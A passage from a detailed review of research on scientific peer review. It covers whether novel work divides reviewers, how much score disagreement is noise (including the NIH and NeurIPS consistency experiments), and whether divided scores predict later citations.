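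## Do novel ideas divide reviewers more than familiar ones?

The other half of the complaint is that reviewers disagree more about unusual work, whatever its average score. The best-known evidence comes from studies of people rating business pitches, films and sandwiches, but the few studies of scientists judging research mostly don't find this pattern. Scientists seem to disagree more when they doubt that a project will work.

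An idea might divide reviewers because it is new to everyone, because it could fail, or because some of them are unfamiliar with it. Unfamiliarity is different from novelty. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* gives the example of an idea that is new to an organization but familiar to the manager whose team developed it. The reverse is at least as common in peer review, where a method that one specialty has used for decades can be new to a reviewer from another.

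### Pitches, films and sandwiches

Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot published five studies of novelty and disagreement in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. One used 1,088 ventures pitched on *Shark Tank*, a television show in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. As Misirlisoy recounts in *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial*, 1,927 people recruited online rated the novelty of the pitches from 1 to 7. Another 1,000 people then judged the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel pitches. Their judgments varied 7.28 percent more for the most novel pitches than for the least novel.

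Johnson and Proudfoot found a similar pattern in 523 audience evaluations of films that premiered at the Sundance festival between 2015 and 2022, according to the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*. Ratings varied more in categories meant for unconventional films, such as NEXT and Midnight, than in the standard drama and documentary categories. This comparison is weaker than the first because the categories differ in more than novelty. Midnight includes a lot of horror, which some people dislike whether or not it is novel.

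Another study used abstract art, according to Nautilus. In the most informative study, hospitality workers rated how well each of 40 sandwich ideas would sell, and they disagreed more about the unusual ones. But when the question was about a restaurant specializing in sandwiches that no one had tried before, they disagreed more about the conventional ones.

The sandwiches were equally novel under both questions, so novelty alone can't explain the reversal. Johnson and Proudfoot argue that people have few shared standards for judging a new idea and fall back on their own experience, which differs from person to person. Johnson saw this happen in the US Army in Afghanistan in 2010, after proposing that soldiers leave their armored vehicles and search for buried bombs on foot. Some colleagues called the idea brilliant, and others said Johnson wouldn't survive two weeks. The critics were thinking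 of Iraq, where the bombs were different and the tactic would have been terrible.

The size of the effect depends on how one measures it. In *We already knew there's a bias against creativity*, Johnson told Swift that the average effect across the studies was 0.63 standard deviations, which means that about 75 percent of highly novel ideas divide people more than the average conventional idea does. This is compatible with the 7.28 percent figure because, if most ideas divide people to a similar extent, even a small increase in disagreement will make a novel idea more divisive than most conventional ones.

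The smaller figure matters more to a funder. In the earlier example, three reviewers score a proposal with a true mean of 6 against a funding line of 7. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, increasing it by 7.28 percent raises the chance of funding from 12 to 14 percent. An effect of this size would make little difference to which proposals get funded.

Part of the effect may also come from the rating scale, because its upper limit means that a lower average can go with a wider spread. Participants tended to judge novel ideas slightly less useful on average. Johnson finds the wider spread in their ratings more striking for that reason, because larger numbers usually vary more than smaller ones, but that holds for quantities with no upper limit, such as prices. The sandwich reversal could have the same cause as well if conventional sandwiches got lower ratings when the question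 favored new ones. However, a small drop in the average would have little effect. On a seven-point scale, lowering the mean from 5 to 4.8 raises the largest possible standard deviation by only about 2 percent.

In the last study, 401 investors considered a product after seeing a graph of ratings that supposedly came from experts and colleagues. The average rating was always the same, but the ratings were close together for some investors and far apart for others. Misirlisoy reports that investors were 18 percent more likely to invest when the ratings were close together. They took disagreement as a sign of risk. Johnson thinks this is a mistake when the idea is new, because we should expect new ideas to get mixed reviews, and advises asking the critics what standard they are using.

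Johnson also sees a problem for creativity research, which for forty years has mostly measured creativity by averaging judges' ratings of ideas. If judges agree less about novel ideas, that average is least reliable for the ideas that interest these researchers most. But the people in these studies were mainly online volunteers, festival audiences, hospitality workers and investors. None were scientists judging research, and scientists have more training in common.

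### Do scientists disagree more about novel research?

The largest test with scientists, *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), did not find that novel ideas divide reviewers more than familiar ones. It used records of 27,323 manuscripts submitted to two biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 47 physics journals from one publisher.

The novelty measure is based on each manuscript's reference list. For every pair of journals on the list, it compares how often papers cite the two together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. A manuscript's novelty score reflects its more unusual pairs, and a separate conventionality score reflects its typical pair. A manuscript can therefore score high on both if it adds a few surprising sources to an otherwise standard list.

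Journals accepted 32 percent of the manuscripts overall. After adjusting for conventionality and other differences, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Conventionality helped more, with the most conventional fifth 19.9 points ahead of the least conventional. Novel papers did well mainly because of the editors. Reviewers were about equally positive at every level of novelty, but among papers with equally positive reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth at a rate 7 points higher than the least novel fifth. At *Cell* the difference was 18 points.

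Teplitskiy and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the reviewers' first recommendations, counting a rejection as 0 and anything else as 1. Disagreement was similar in all five novelty groups, so novel papers probably don't split reviewers over rejection much more often than less novel ones do.

The test doesn't rule out milder disagreement, because it counts two reviewers as agreeing even if one wants to publish a paper as it stands and the other demands major revisions. It also covers only manuscripts that editors sent out for review, and it omits *Cell Reports* because its reviewers' recommendations weren't available. The team took most reference lists from published versions, so it had to leave out rejected papers that it couldn't trace to a later publication, which made up about half of all rejections at *Cell*. If the strangest papers split their reviewers and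 were never published, the study would have missed them.

In the medical school experiment, Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel grant proposals, even though reviewers might be expected to disagree more about novel ideas that have no results yet. Their ten-point scale avoids the main weakness of the journal study.

The experiment was small, so its result counts against a large effect of novelty on disagreement but is compatible with a small one. With about 14 ratings per proposal, an estimate of one proposal's standard deviation is typically off by about 20 percent. Averaging over the 30 proposals in the most novel fifth reduces the error to nearly 4 percent. A difference of 7 percent, as in the *Shark Tank* study, would still be at the edge of what the experiment could detect.

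Conference data point the same way, though less directly. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found almost no relationship between the spread of reviewers' scores on accepted ICLR papers and how disruptive those papers later became. However, the disruption index reflects later influence, so it may miss papers that looked odd to their reviewers but never became influential.

### Disagreement about what is new

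Reviewers can also disagree about whether a paper is novel. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) covers 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications*, a journal that publishes many of its reviews. Yang and Zhang used language models to find sentences where authors promote their contribution and sentences where reviewers assess its novelty.

Authors mostly promoted their results, with 87 percent of papers claiming a new finding, 38 percent a theoretical advance and 30 percent a new method. Reviewers looked at novelty more broadly. Half of their comments on it were about results, 28 percent about methods and 22 percent about theory. Two reviewers who both care about novelty can therefore reach opposite verdicts, for instance if one focuses on a paper's new result and the other on its old method.

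Yang and Zhang then looked at promotional words such as "unique" and "revolutionary". Among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more about the novelty of those that used more of these words. The relationship was weak among very novel and very conventional papers. Yang and Zhang suggest that wording sways reviewers mainly when the evidence is ambiguous.

That is plausible, but the measure of disagreement is crude. A reviewer who praises a paper's novelty in one sentence gets a 2, one who doesn't mention it gets a 0, and one who criticizes it gets a −1. Silence is scored as further from praise than from criticism, so some of the measured disagreement may only show that one reviewer wrote more than another. Yang and Zhang also didn't test whether disagreement rises with novelty, and their sample included only accepted papers.

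*Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed reviews of 8,000 papers from the same journal and found that authors contested criticism of a paper's novelty or contribution more often than any other kind. Reviewers were also more likely to be split when their criticism was harsher on average. But disputes over novelty don't show that novel papers are more divisive, because a reviewer may be complaining that a paper isn't novel enough.

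### Does risk divide reviewers?

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested the effect of risk while keeping novelty the same. They recruited 605 scientists who had recently reviewed grants for NIH or under a similar system. Each read two invented proposal summaries, as if hearing them from an assigned reviewer at a panel meeting, and scored them on NIH's nine-point scale.

Everyone read one summary with no weaknesses and another with a randomly assigned risk: an inexperienced lead scientist, an experiment whose failure would prevent the rest of the project, or both. The description of the project's innovation, which suggested a very novel hypothesis, did not change.

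Risky proposals got lower scores, and their scores varied more. Most reviewers agreed that risk should lower the score. When a proposal had both risks, 88 percent scored it below the safe one. They disagreed about how much to deduct, and Gallo and Schmaling point out that reviewers usually get no guidance on converting a risk into a score. Personality didn't seem to matter much. Reviewers' openness to experience, which the researchers measured with a standard questionnaire and used as a proxy for risk tolerance, did not predict overall scores.

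Some of the extra spread must come from the ceiling on the converted scale, because the researchers wrote the flawless summary to earn an 8 or a 9 and the risky ones to earn between 5 and 7. But the ceiling probably isn't the whole explanation, because reviewers disagreed more about the fragile experiment than about the inexperienced scientist, even though these two summaries with a single risk had similar median scores.

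The experiment has other limits. Reviewers of real grants see more than a summary of 300 to 400 words, and fewer than one in ten invited scientists took part. The "risks" were also weaknesses, since a better plan might not have made everything depend on one experiment. Reviewers may disagree less about a risk that no plan could avoid.

An experiment at a large drug company suggests one way risk could produce disagreement. In *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, Krieger and Nanda (2021) asked 141 participants, most of them company scientists, to score 12 internal research projects from 1 to 5 on five qualities. In half of the 503 evaluations, a project's highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points. Projects with uneven scores tended to score high on transformational potential and low on feasibility or speed.

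Krieger and Nanda studied differences within one person's scores, not disagreement between people. But uneven projects can also increase disagreement between reviewers, because reviewers may weight the qualities differently. Suppose two reviewers both give a project 5 for potential and 2 for feasibility. If one gives potential three times the weight of feasibility, the overall score is 4.25. If the other does the opposite, it is 2.75. A project with 3.5 on both qualities gets 3.5 from each of them. NIH reviewers choose their own weights, so they could easily disagree in this way.

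The drug company set weights for its criteria and gave potential the most weight. But when participants divided 100 hypothetical dollars among the four projects in a session, they gave uneven projects less than their own weighted scores implied. Each point by which a project's potential exceeded its speed reduced its allocation by about 9.5 percent of an average project's share. Only 61 people completed this part, but the result suggests that reviewers may replace a funder's weights with their own, usually in favor of safety.

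### Does unfamiliarity divide reviewers?

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Outside experts chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers who assessed applications in depth. The gap between the experts and ordinary panel members was smaller, about 10 percent, because reviewing in depth was itself associated with slightly less disagreement. Before the analysis, the researchers had predicted that the experts would disagree less than other reviewers, as they should if disagreement came from not knowing the subject.

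Funders did not assign these reviewers at random. They may call in outside experts for the applications that are hardest to judge, and panel members who work together may come to use the scale similarly. Boudreau and colleagues did assign evaluators at random and found that scores varied no more among evaluators far from a proposal's topic than among those close to it. Neither study suggests that unfamiliarity is a major source of disagreement among scientists, though all of these reviewers knew how to read a research proposal. The general public may be different, and Johnson and Proudfoot's explanation that people lack standards for judging novel ideas is most convincing for that group.

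For grant proposals, risk is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, although the only direct evidence is one experiment with invented summaries. The evidence that novelty divides people is stronger for consumer products and entertainment than for proposals, and there is little sign that novelty divides reviewers of finished papers. So a funder that sought out proposals with divided scores might get many with doubtful methods and few extra with new ideas.

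## How much reviewer disagreement is noise?

Divided scores are useful to a funder only if they reflect something about the proposal. If they differ because one reviewer was harsh or read it hurriedly, three other reviewers might well have agreed with each other.

### What goes into a score

A score can be written as a sum of parts:

score = overall average + proposal quality + reviewer harshness + reviewer-specific judgment + chance

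Suppose the average score across all proposals is 6. A proposal is one point better than average, but its reviewer marks everything half a point low, takes two points off for a statistical method they distrust, and takes off another half point because they are tired at the end of a long day. The score is 6 + 1 − 0.5 − 2 − 0.5, or 4.

"Quality" here means only the average opinion of all qualified reviewers, who could all be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references. Reviewer-specific judgment is an opinion of one proposal that the reviewer would still hold next month, and chance is whatever would have changed by then. Hesselberg and colleagues borrow terms for the last three parts from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein: level noise,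 pattern noise and occasion noise. But a reviewer's lasting objection to one proposal may be correct, and the word "noise" implies that it is an error.

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in proposal quality. If Q, H, J and C are the variances of quality, harshness, judgment and chance, and each proposal has its own reviewers, the reliability of a single score is Q / (Q + H + J + C). The reliability of the average of n reviewers' scores is Q / (Q + (H + J + C)/n). A single-score reliability of 0.25 becomes 0.5 with three reviewers and 0.75 with nine. Averaging shrinks J along with C, so it treats a well-founded objection the same way as chance variation in a reviewer's score.

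Harshness seems to be the smallest part. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference, fitted a model of this kind to about 6,000 of its scores and estimated a variance of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for everything else. In the Norwegian grant data, adjusting for each reviewer's usual severity reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Correcting harsh reviewers' scores would therefore leave most disagreement in place.

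### Good proposals are hard to tell apart

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers score 25 real applications in a mock NIH review. All 25 had won funding, either at once or after revision. The estimated reliability was zero, meaning that two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than two reviewers of different applications.

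Part of the disagreement came from how reviewers converted weaknesses into scores. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a report from the team's university, quotes Pier as saying that each reviewer did this consistently but that different reviewers did it differently. Two reviewers could share the same view of the science in a proposal with three weaknesses, yet one might give it a 7 and the other a 4.

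In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) replied that a sample of good applications was bound to produce a low figure. If all the proposals are about equally good, Q is close to zero, and so is reliability, however careful the reviewers are. They analyzed 2,076 NIH applications from the whole range of submissions and found a reliability of 0.34 for a single score and 0.61 for an average of three. For 72 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. When they kept only the top two-thirds of the NIH applications, the estimate fell to zero. They also showed that with only two or three reviewers per application, standard methods can estimate reliability as zero when it is actually higher.

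The reply is right in principle, but the drop to zero exaggerates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues picked the top applications using the same scores that they then tested, which shrinks the differences between applications but not the disagreement about each one. In the mock review, a different panel had picked the applications. For a rough estimate, suppose that panel's scores had a reliability of 0.61 and it funded the top 18 percent. If quality follows a normal distribution, single-score reliability among the funded applications would fall from 0.34 to about 0.21. If the earlier panel's scores had been perfectly reliable, it would fall to about 0.10. The mock review's confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.14, so its narrow sample explains much, and perhaps all, of the result.

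*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment with a somewhat wider range of applications. In it, 412 scientists scored 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. NIH had funded half the proposals at the first attempt. The other half were the original versions of proposals that NIH had rejected and later funded after revision. With three reviewers, the scores had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take twelve to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count. A funder would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5 on the significance of the research.

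A narrow range of proposal quality is a flaw in a test of peer review as a whole, but funders face the same narrow range near the funding line, once the weak proposals are out. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82 percent of the time for poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for the top ones. Some of that gap is inevitable if most scores fall below the line. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that reviewers might make finer distinctions if funders asked them to compare only strong proposals.

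Discussion doesn't solve the problem, because each panel can settle on its own view. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, describe four mock panels, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels.

### The same papers, two committees

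In 2014, NeurIPS directly measured the role of chance in its review process by having two independent committees judge the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence report that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of them (26 percent). Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 percent. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 percent. As before, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

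Many of these were close calls. The chairs who recommended decisions could mark a paper as one that might move up or down. If such near misses count as agreement, the figure drops from 23 to 16 percent. When the two committees split on a paper, the organizers later showed each chair the other committee's reviews. In 48 percent of responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 percent the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent the chair thought the other committee was right.

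The two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. Agreement within one committee is therefore weak evidence that the field agrees. The committees also differed more about the best papers. One picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

The correlation between the two committees' average scores gives another estimate of reliability. In 2021 it was 0.575 before discussion, which implies a reliability for a single score of 0.25 if committees had four reviewers or 0.31 if they had three. The 2014 correlation of 0.55 implies about 0.29. Cortes and Lawrence's model gives a higher figure, 0.50 after correcting for reviewers' harshness. They treat this as consistent with the 0.55, but the 0.50 is a predicted correlation between two individual reviewers, while the 0.55 is between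 committee averages. For averages of three reviewers, the model predicts about 0.75. The observed correlation was lower, so reviewers on the same committee must have agreed more than the quality of the papers can explain. Discussion may be the reason, as in the mock NIH panels.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements. Using public scores, Huang estimates that two ICLR committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The true figure is probably a little higher, because when Huang tested the method on the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement and the actual figure was 26.6. ICLR publishes only the scores that reviewers settle on after discussion, and Huang's model counts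 some of the resulting agreement as a sign of quality.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers ranked pairs of papers the same way 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If scores are normally distributed, the reliability of a single score is about a third.

These estimates are fairly similar. Across all submissions, between a fifth and a third of the variance in individual scores comes from the proposal or paper, and the share is smaller among the strongest submissions. Most of the rest is a mixture of judgment and chance. None of these studies had reviewers rescore the same work afresh, so they don't show how much of that mixture is noise.

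### Does a 5 mean the same thing in every field?

Reviewers in different research areas may also use the scale differently. Xu and colleagues compared acceptance rates for ICLR papers on different topics with the same mean score. Among papers with a mean near 5 between 2021 and 2026, the conference accepted 53 percent in the five most successful topics and 7 percent in the five least successful. Chance accounts for some of that difference, because with about 80 papers per topic, the top and bottom five of 55 topics would differ by nearly 20 percentage points even if every topic had the same underlying rate. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 points.

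Topic still helped predict acceptance after the team adjusted for score and year. Chairs may be correcting for areas that score harshly, or they may favor some topics; the data fit both explanations. Either way, a proposal that falls between two areas could get divided scores because its reviewers learned different scales. Pooled scores also look more reliable than they are, because differences in standards between areas show up as differences in quality between papers.

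### Three reviewers cannot measure disagreement

A funder who wants to reward or investigate disagreement has to measure it first, usually from about three scores. If n scores are independent and normally distributed with true variance σ², the usual estimate of the variance (with n − 1 as the divisor) has a standard error, or typical error, of

σ² × √(2 / (n − 1))

The standard error of the estimated variance in ratings is as large as the variance itself with three reviewers, and about a quarter of the variance with thirty.

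Suppose the true standard deviation of reviewers' scores on a proposal is 1.5. In the middle 95 percent of cases, the standard deviation among three reviewers will be between 0.2 and 2.9. The same proposal could easily look uncontroversial or bitterly contested, depending on which three people review it. With thirty reviewers, the range is 1.1 to 1.9.

Comparing how much reviewers disagree about different proposals is just as difficult. If the true standard deviation of scores is twice as large for one proposal as for another, panels of three will still misjudge which is larger one time in five. If it is 7 percent larger, as it was for the most novel *Shark Tank* pitches, the panels will be right only 53 percent of the time. If every proposal had the same true standard deviation of 1.5, about one in six would still get scores at least as spread out as 8, 6 and 4. A funder that picked proposals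 for their widely spread scores would therefore pick many of them by chance.

Small panels can also make disagreement look like a property of the proposal. Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each reviewer's score was from the average for that application, and 24 percent of the variation in this distance lay between applications. A figure like this can arise even when no application is inherently divisive, because reviewers of the same application share an average. Two reviewers are always equally far from their average. With three reviewers whose scores differ purely by chance, about 22 percent of the variation would lie between applications.

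### Telling principled disagreement from chance

The simplest test is to ask the same reviewers to score the same proposal again, after enough time to forget their first score. Suppose two reviewers typically differ by 2 points, while one reviewer's two scores typically differ by 1. Because variance depends on squared differences, chance would account for a quarter of the variance within proposals. The rest would come from differences in reviewers' harshness and in their lasting judgments of the proposal. Reviewers who remember their first score will tend to repeat it, which makes chance look smaller than it is.

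Another test is to assign many reviewers to each proposal. With thirty scores, one could see whether opinions form two camps or a single broad spread. Forscher and colleagues came close, with 26 reviewers per proposal, but they used the scores to estimate reliability, not to look for camps. A less demanding test is to have two independent panels score the same proposals and check whether those that divide one panel also divide the other. If the spread of scores is only chance, one panel's spread will not predict the other's.

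If a field has known schools of thought, a funder can sort reviewers by school before looking at their scores. With three reviewers from each school, the six scores can be divided between the schools in 20 ways, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that luck alone will put every score from the favorable school above every score from the other. With four from each, the chance is 1 in 70. One school may also be harsher, so both should score a proposal from each side. If each school gives its own side's proposal an 8 and the other's a 4, harshness can't explain the difference. Loyalty still could, so the reviewers' reasons matter too.

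The NeurIPS chairs' comments show how reviewers' reasons can help explain disagreement. Some committees disagreed about the value of a contribution or the seriousness of a limitation. In other cases, one committee had found a faulty proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. Disagreement caused by a missed error is neither chance nor a difference of principle, and it should end once everyone has checked the error. A dispute that remains after both sides accept the same facts is more likely to be principled. Agreement after discussion is harder to interpret, since reviewers may have learned something or may just have given way. Reviewers can also invent plausible reasons for a careless score, so an independent expert should check whether the stated reasons apply to the proposal.

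The philosopher Carole Lee, one of Erosheva's coauthors, argued in 2012 that some of this disagreement is proper. Experts can share the same criteria, such as originality and rigor, and still reasonably interpret or weigh them differently. Low reliability can therefore result from either arbitrary scoring or reasonable disagreement. Funders may also deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise, and Erosheva and colleagues, citing Lee, say this can lower reliability while improving decisions. To find such differences, a funder could ask reviewers to score each criterion and state the weights they used. If two reviewers give the same scores but weigh the criteria differently, the funder can decide which weights fit its aims.

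Training reviewers to agree could therefore remove good disagreement along with bad. Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues (2021), in *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?*, studied more than 52,000 proposals to European Union research programs. Reviewers with experience in a particular funding scheme gave scores closer to their colleagues' average, while experience with other schemes made no difference. They conclude that reviewers learn a scheme's standards and that this reduces unwarranted disagreement. That is plausible, but they assume that the average is roughly the correct score. Experienced reviewers might instead have learned what their colleagues tend to like. Comparing the reasons that new and experienced reviewers give for their scores would help distinguish these explanations.

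## Does reviewer disagreement predict high-impact research?

Most studies that check reviewers' scores against later results measure impact by citations, meaning how many later papers cite the work. The mean score predicts citations better than disagreement does. If disagreement were a sign of hidden value, projects with divided scores would have more impact than projects with the same mean score whose reviewers agreed. Nobody has yet properly tested whether disagreement helps to predict rare breakthroughs.

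### Evidence from funded grants

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo describe *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* as the first study of this question. Their sample was 227 funded applications from 1999 to 2006. In 2014 they counted citations to the 805 papers these grants had produced, adjusting for field and year of publication.

Grants with better mean scores led to more citations, and those with the very best scores received about twice the average. Neither the standard deviation nor the range of a grant's scores was associated with citations after adjusting for the mean.

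Projects that divide reviewers might still be riskier, with more failures and a few huge successes that leave the average unchanged. Their citations would then be more spread out. Barnett and colleagues measured the spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and found that it shrank slightly as disagreement grew. But this measure leaves out the top quarter of grants, where any breakthroughs would be. They chose it because one grant distorted the standard deviation, with 104 times the average number of citations, while the next highest had 34 times. An earlier analysis of the same grants by Gallo and colleagues (2014), *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, also set aside one extreme success. That grant's mean score was 4.7 on a converted scale where 5 is the best, so reviewers had generally liked it.

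The study could measure disagreement fairly well, an advantage over most others, because its panels had a median of ten reviewers. Suppose the true variance of scores differs between proposals, with a standard deviation equal to half its average, and is correlated with later impact. If scores are normally distributed, the correlation measured from three scores per proposal would be only about 40 percent as strong as the true one, compared with about 70 percent for ten scores.

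### What funded projects cannot show

Scores of 9, 9 and 5 have the same spread as scores of 9, 5 and 5. But if the funding line is 7, the proposal with a lone critic is funded with a mean of 7.7, while the one with a lone supporter is rejected with a mean of 6.3. A sample of funded projects therefore includes many proposals with a lone critic and very few with a lone supporter. It also excludes every proposal whose mean fell below the line because of a lone critic.

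Barnett and colleagues were able to test whether lone critics tend to be wrong. If so, a grant scored 9, 9 and 5 should have more impact than one scored 8, 8 and 7, which has the same mean. The study found no sign of this, although its estimates for the most divided grants are very uncertain. It offers almost no evidence about lone supporters.

Wang cites Lindner and Nakamura, who argued in 2015 that a correlation between scores and citations among funded grants is not a valid test of peer review. The funding cutoff excludes most low-scoring proposals, the few that are funded anyway are atypical, and funders often renegotiate projects after review. Barnett and colleagues answer that if scores are informative, better scores should go with more citations even among funded projects. That is a fair defense of their result for the mean score, but their data still lack the rejected proposals that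 only one reviewer supported.

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the accepted papers. Among the rejected papers that they could trace, higher scores did go with more citations. A study limited to accepted papers would have missed this relationship.

Jiang and colleagues' study of *Nature Communications* reviews has the same weakness, since the journal had accepted all 8,000 papers. Papers that drew more severe criticism received slightly more citations over the next three years, about 4 percent more for each extra point on a ten-point severity scale. Citations were also about 10 percent higher for each extra point on a similar scale of how much work the revisions took.

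The team never compared reviewer disagreement with citations. Harsher criticism was weakly associated with both, but that doesn't imply that divisive papers are cited more. The closest thing the team tested was how often authors rebutted criticism. Rebuttals were more common when more reviewers dissented, but had no overall relationship with citations, although they did go with more citations when the argument was about a paper's novelty or central concepts. Selection could also explain why harshly criticized papers were cited more. An editor who publishes a paper despite harsh reviews has probably seen something valuable in it, so such papers may do well even if harsh reviews are usually a bad sign.

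### Following the rejected papers

Researchers can still cite a rejected conference paper, whereas a rejected research proposal may never become a project. Wang's 2026 study covers 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, when reviewers could choose from only four scores. Wang examines which of these papers the conference should have added if it had had room for a few more each year, setting the number of extra places at 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the papers accepted that year. At 10 percent, the conference would have added 686 papers in total.

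Wang compared several rules for choosing which rejected papers would fill the places. One takes the papers with the highest mean scores, which amounts to lowering the acceptance line. Others take the papers with the highest single score or the largest variance. Another favors papers with one strong supporter, imitating the golden ticket, a scarce vote that lets one reviewer fund a proposal the panel would reject. It ranks papers by how much the gap between their highest and second-highest scores exceeds the gap that a linear formula predicts from the mean score and the number of reviewers. Wang compared these rules with a lottery among all the rejected papers.

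The outcome is a paper's citation percentile among papers submitted in the same year. Wang counted citations over two years. The table shows how many percentile points each rule gained over the lottery, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Rule | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 10.7 (2.7 to 16.0) | 7.0 (3.7 to 10.0) | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest score | 9.2 (2.1 to 16.3) | 6.1 (2.8 to 9.4) | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
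| Variance | 0.7 (−6.3 to 8.9) | 0.6 (−2.4 to 4.5) | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Lone support | 3.8 (−6.6 to 10.4) | −2.5 (−5.9 to 1.1) | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

At the 10 percent budget, the mean beat lone support by 7.75 points (4.35 to 11.09), and the highest score beat it by 6.72 (4.34 to 10.24). Lone support did about as well as the lottery. Wang counts a rule as equivalent to the lottery if the 90 percent interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. Lone support passed this test at the 10 percent budget but not at 5 percent. It would have failed with a limit of 3 points, and Wang chose the 5-point limit after seeing preliminary results.

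The gap of 7.75 points is partly a result of how Wang defined lone support. Papers with higher mean ratings tend to get more citations, and the lone-support rule is designed to remove the influence of the mean, so it was likely to do worse than a rule based on the mean. The comparison with the lottery is more informative because it tests whether a lone supporter adds any information beyond the mean, and Wang could not detect that it does.

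The rule also imitates a golden ticket imperfectly. Scores of 6, 3 and 3 have the same gap as 8, 5 and 5, but few reviewers would use their only ticket on a paper they had given a 6. Choosing papers by their highest single score is probably closer to what reviewers would do, and it worked nearly as well as choosing by the mean. But papers with one very high score usually have other good scores too, and the mean accounts for 59 percent of the variation in the highest score. When Wang adjusted for the mean and the number of reviewers, the highest score did no better than the lottery (a difference of −1.29 points, with an interval from −3.42 to 1.23).

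In the cleanest test, which doesn't use rankings, Wang paired rejected papers from the same year that had the same number of reviewers and exactly the same mean score. Only one paper in each pair had a supporter, meaning a reviewer whose score was at or above the estimated acceptance threshold. For example, a paper with scores of 7, 4 and 4 might be paired with one that had three 5s. Outcomes were available for both papers in 698 pairs, and the papers with a supporter finished only 0.17 points higher on average (−2.60 to 2.76). Allowing small differences in the mean score increased the number of pairs to 950 and the estimate to 1.93 points (−0.44 to 4.29), but those differences may account for some of that. Any average advantage for papers with a lone supporter is probably small.

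### Why did variance do better than lone support?

At the 10 percent budget, variance beat lone support by 3.02 points (0.51 to 5.98) but trailed the mean by 4.72 points (1.18 to 7.59). Its lead over the lottery could be due to chance. The lead was positive in five of the seven years, but clearly positive only in 2021.

Both a lone critic and a lone supporter raise variance, so this result could mean that papers with a lone critic are the more promising ones. But it could also arise because Wang adjusted lone support for the mean and did not adjust variance. Most rejected papers have means below the middle of the scale, where a higher mean leaves more room for scores to spread, so ranking by variance may favor papers with higher means. The variance rule and the mean rule chose 67 of the same papers, while two unrelated rules would have shared about 45. This overlap is small, but it could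 explain part of the difference. Adjusting both rules for the mean would make the comparison fairer.

### How far do these results reach?

Wang could not find citation data for 30 percent of the rejected papers. Depending on how often those papers were cited, lone support could have done up to about 30 points better or worse than the lottery. Such extremes are unlikely, because most of the missing data are from recent years. No more than 4 percent of papers lack data in any year up to 2021, but 39 to 45 percent do in each year from 2022. In the sample that stops at 2022, where 86 percent of papers have data, lone support still did no better than the lottery and 11 points worse than the mean. Missing data are therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

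Some reviewers who were alone in supporting a paper may also have given in before anyone recorded their scores. Huang cites research showing that disagreement at ICLR falls by about 9 or 10 percent after authors reply.

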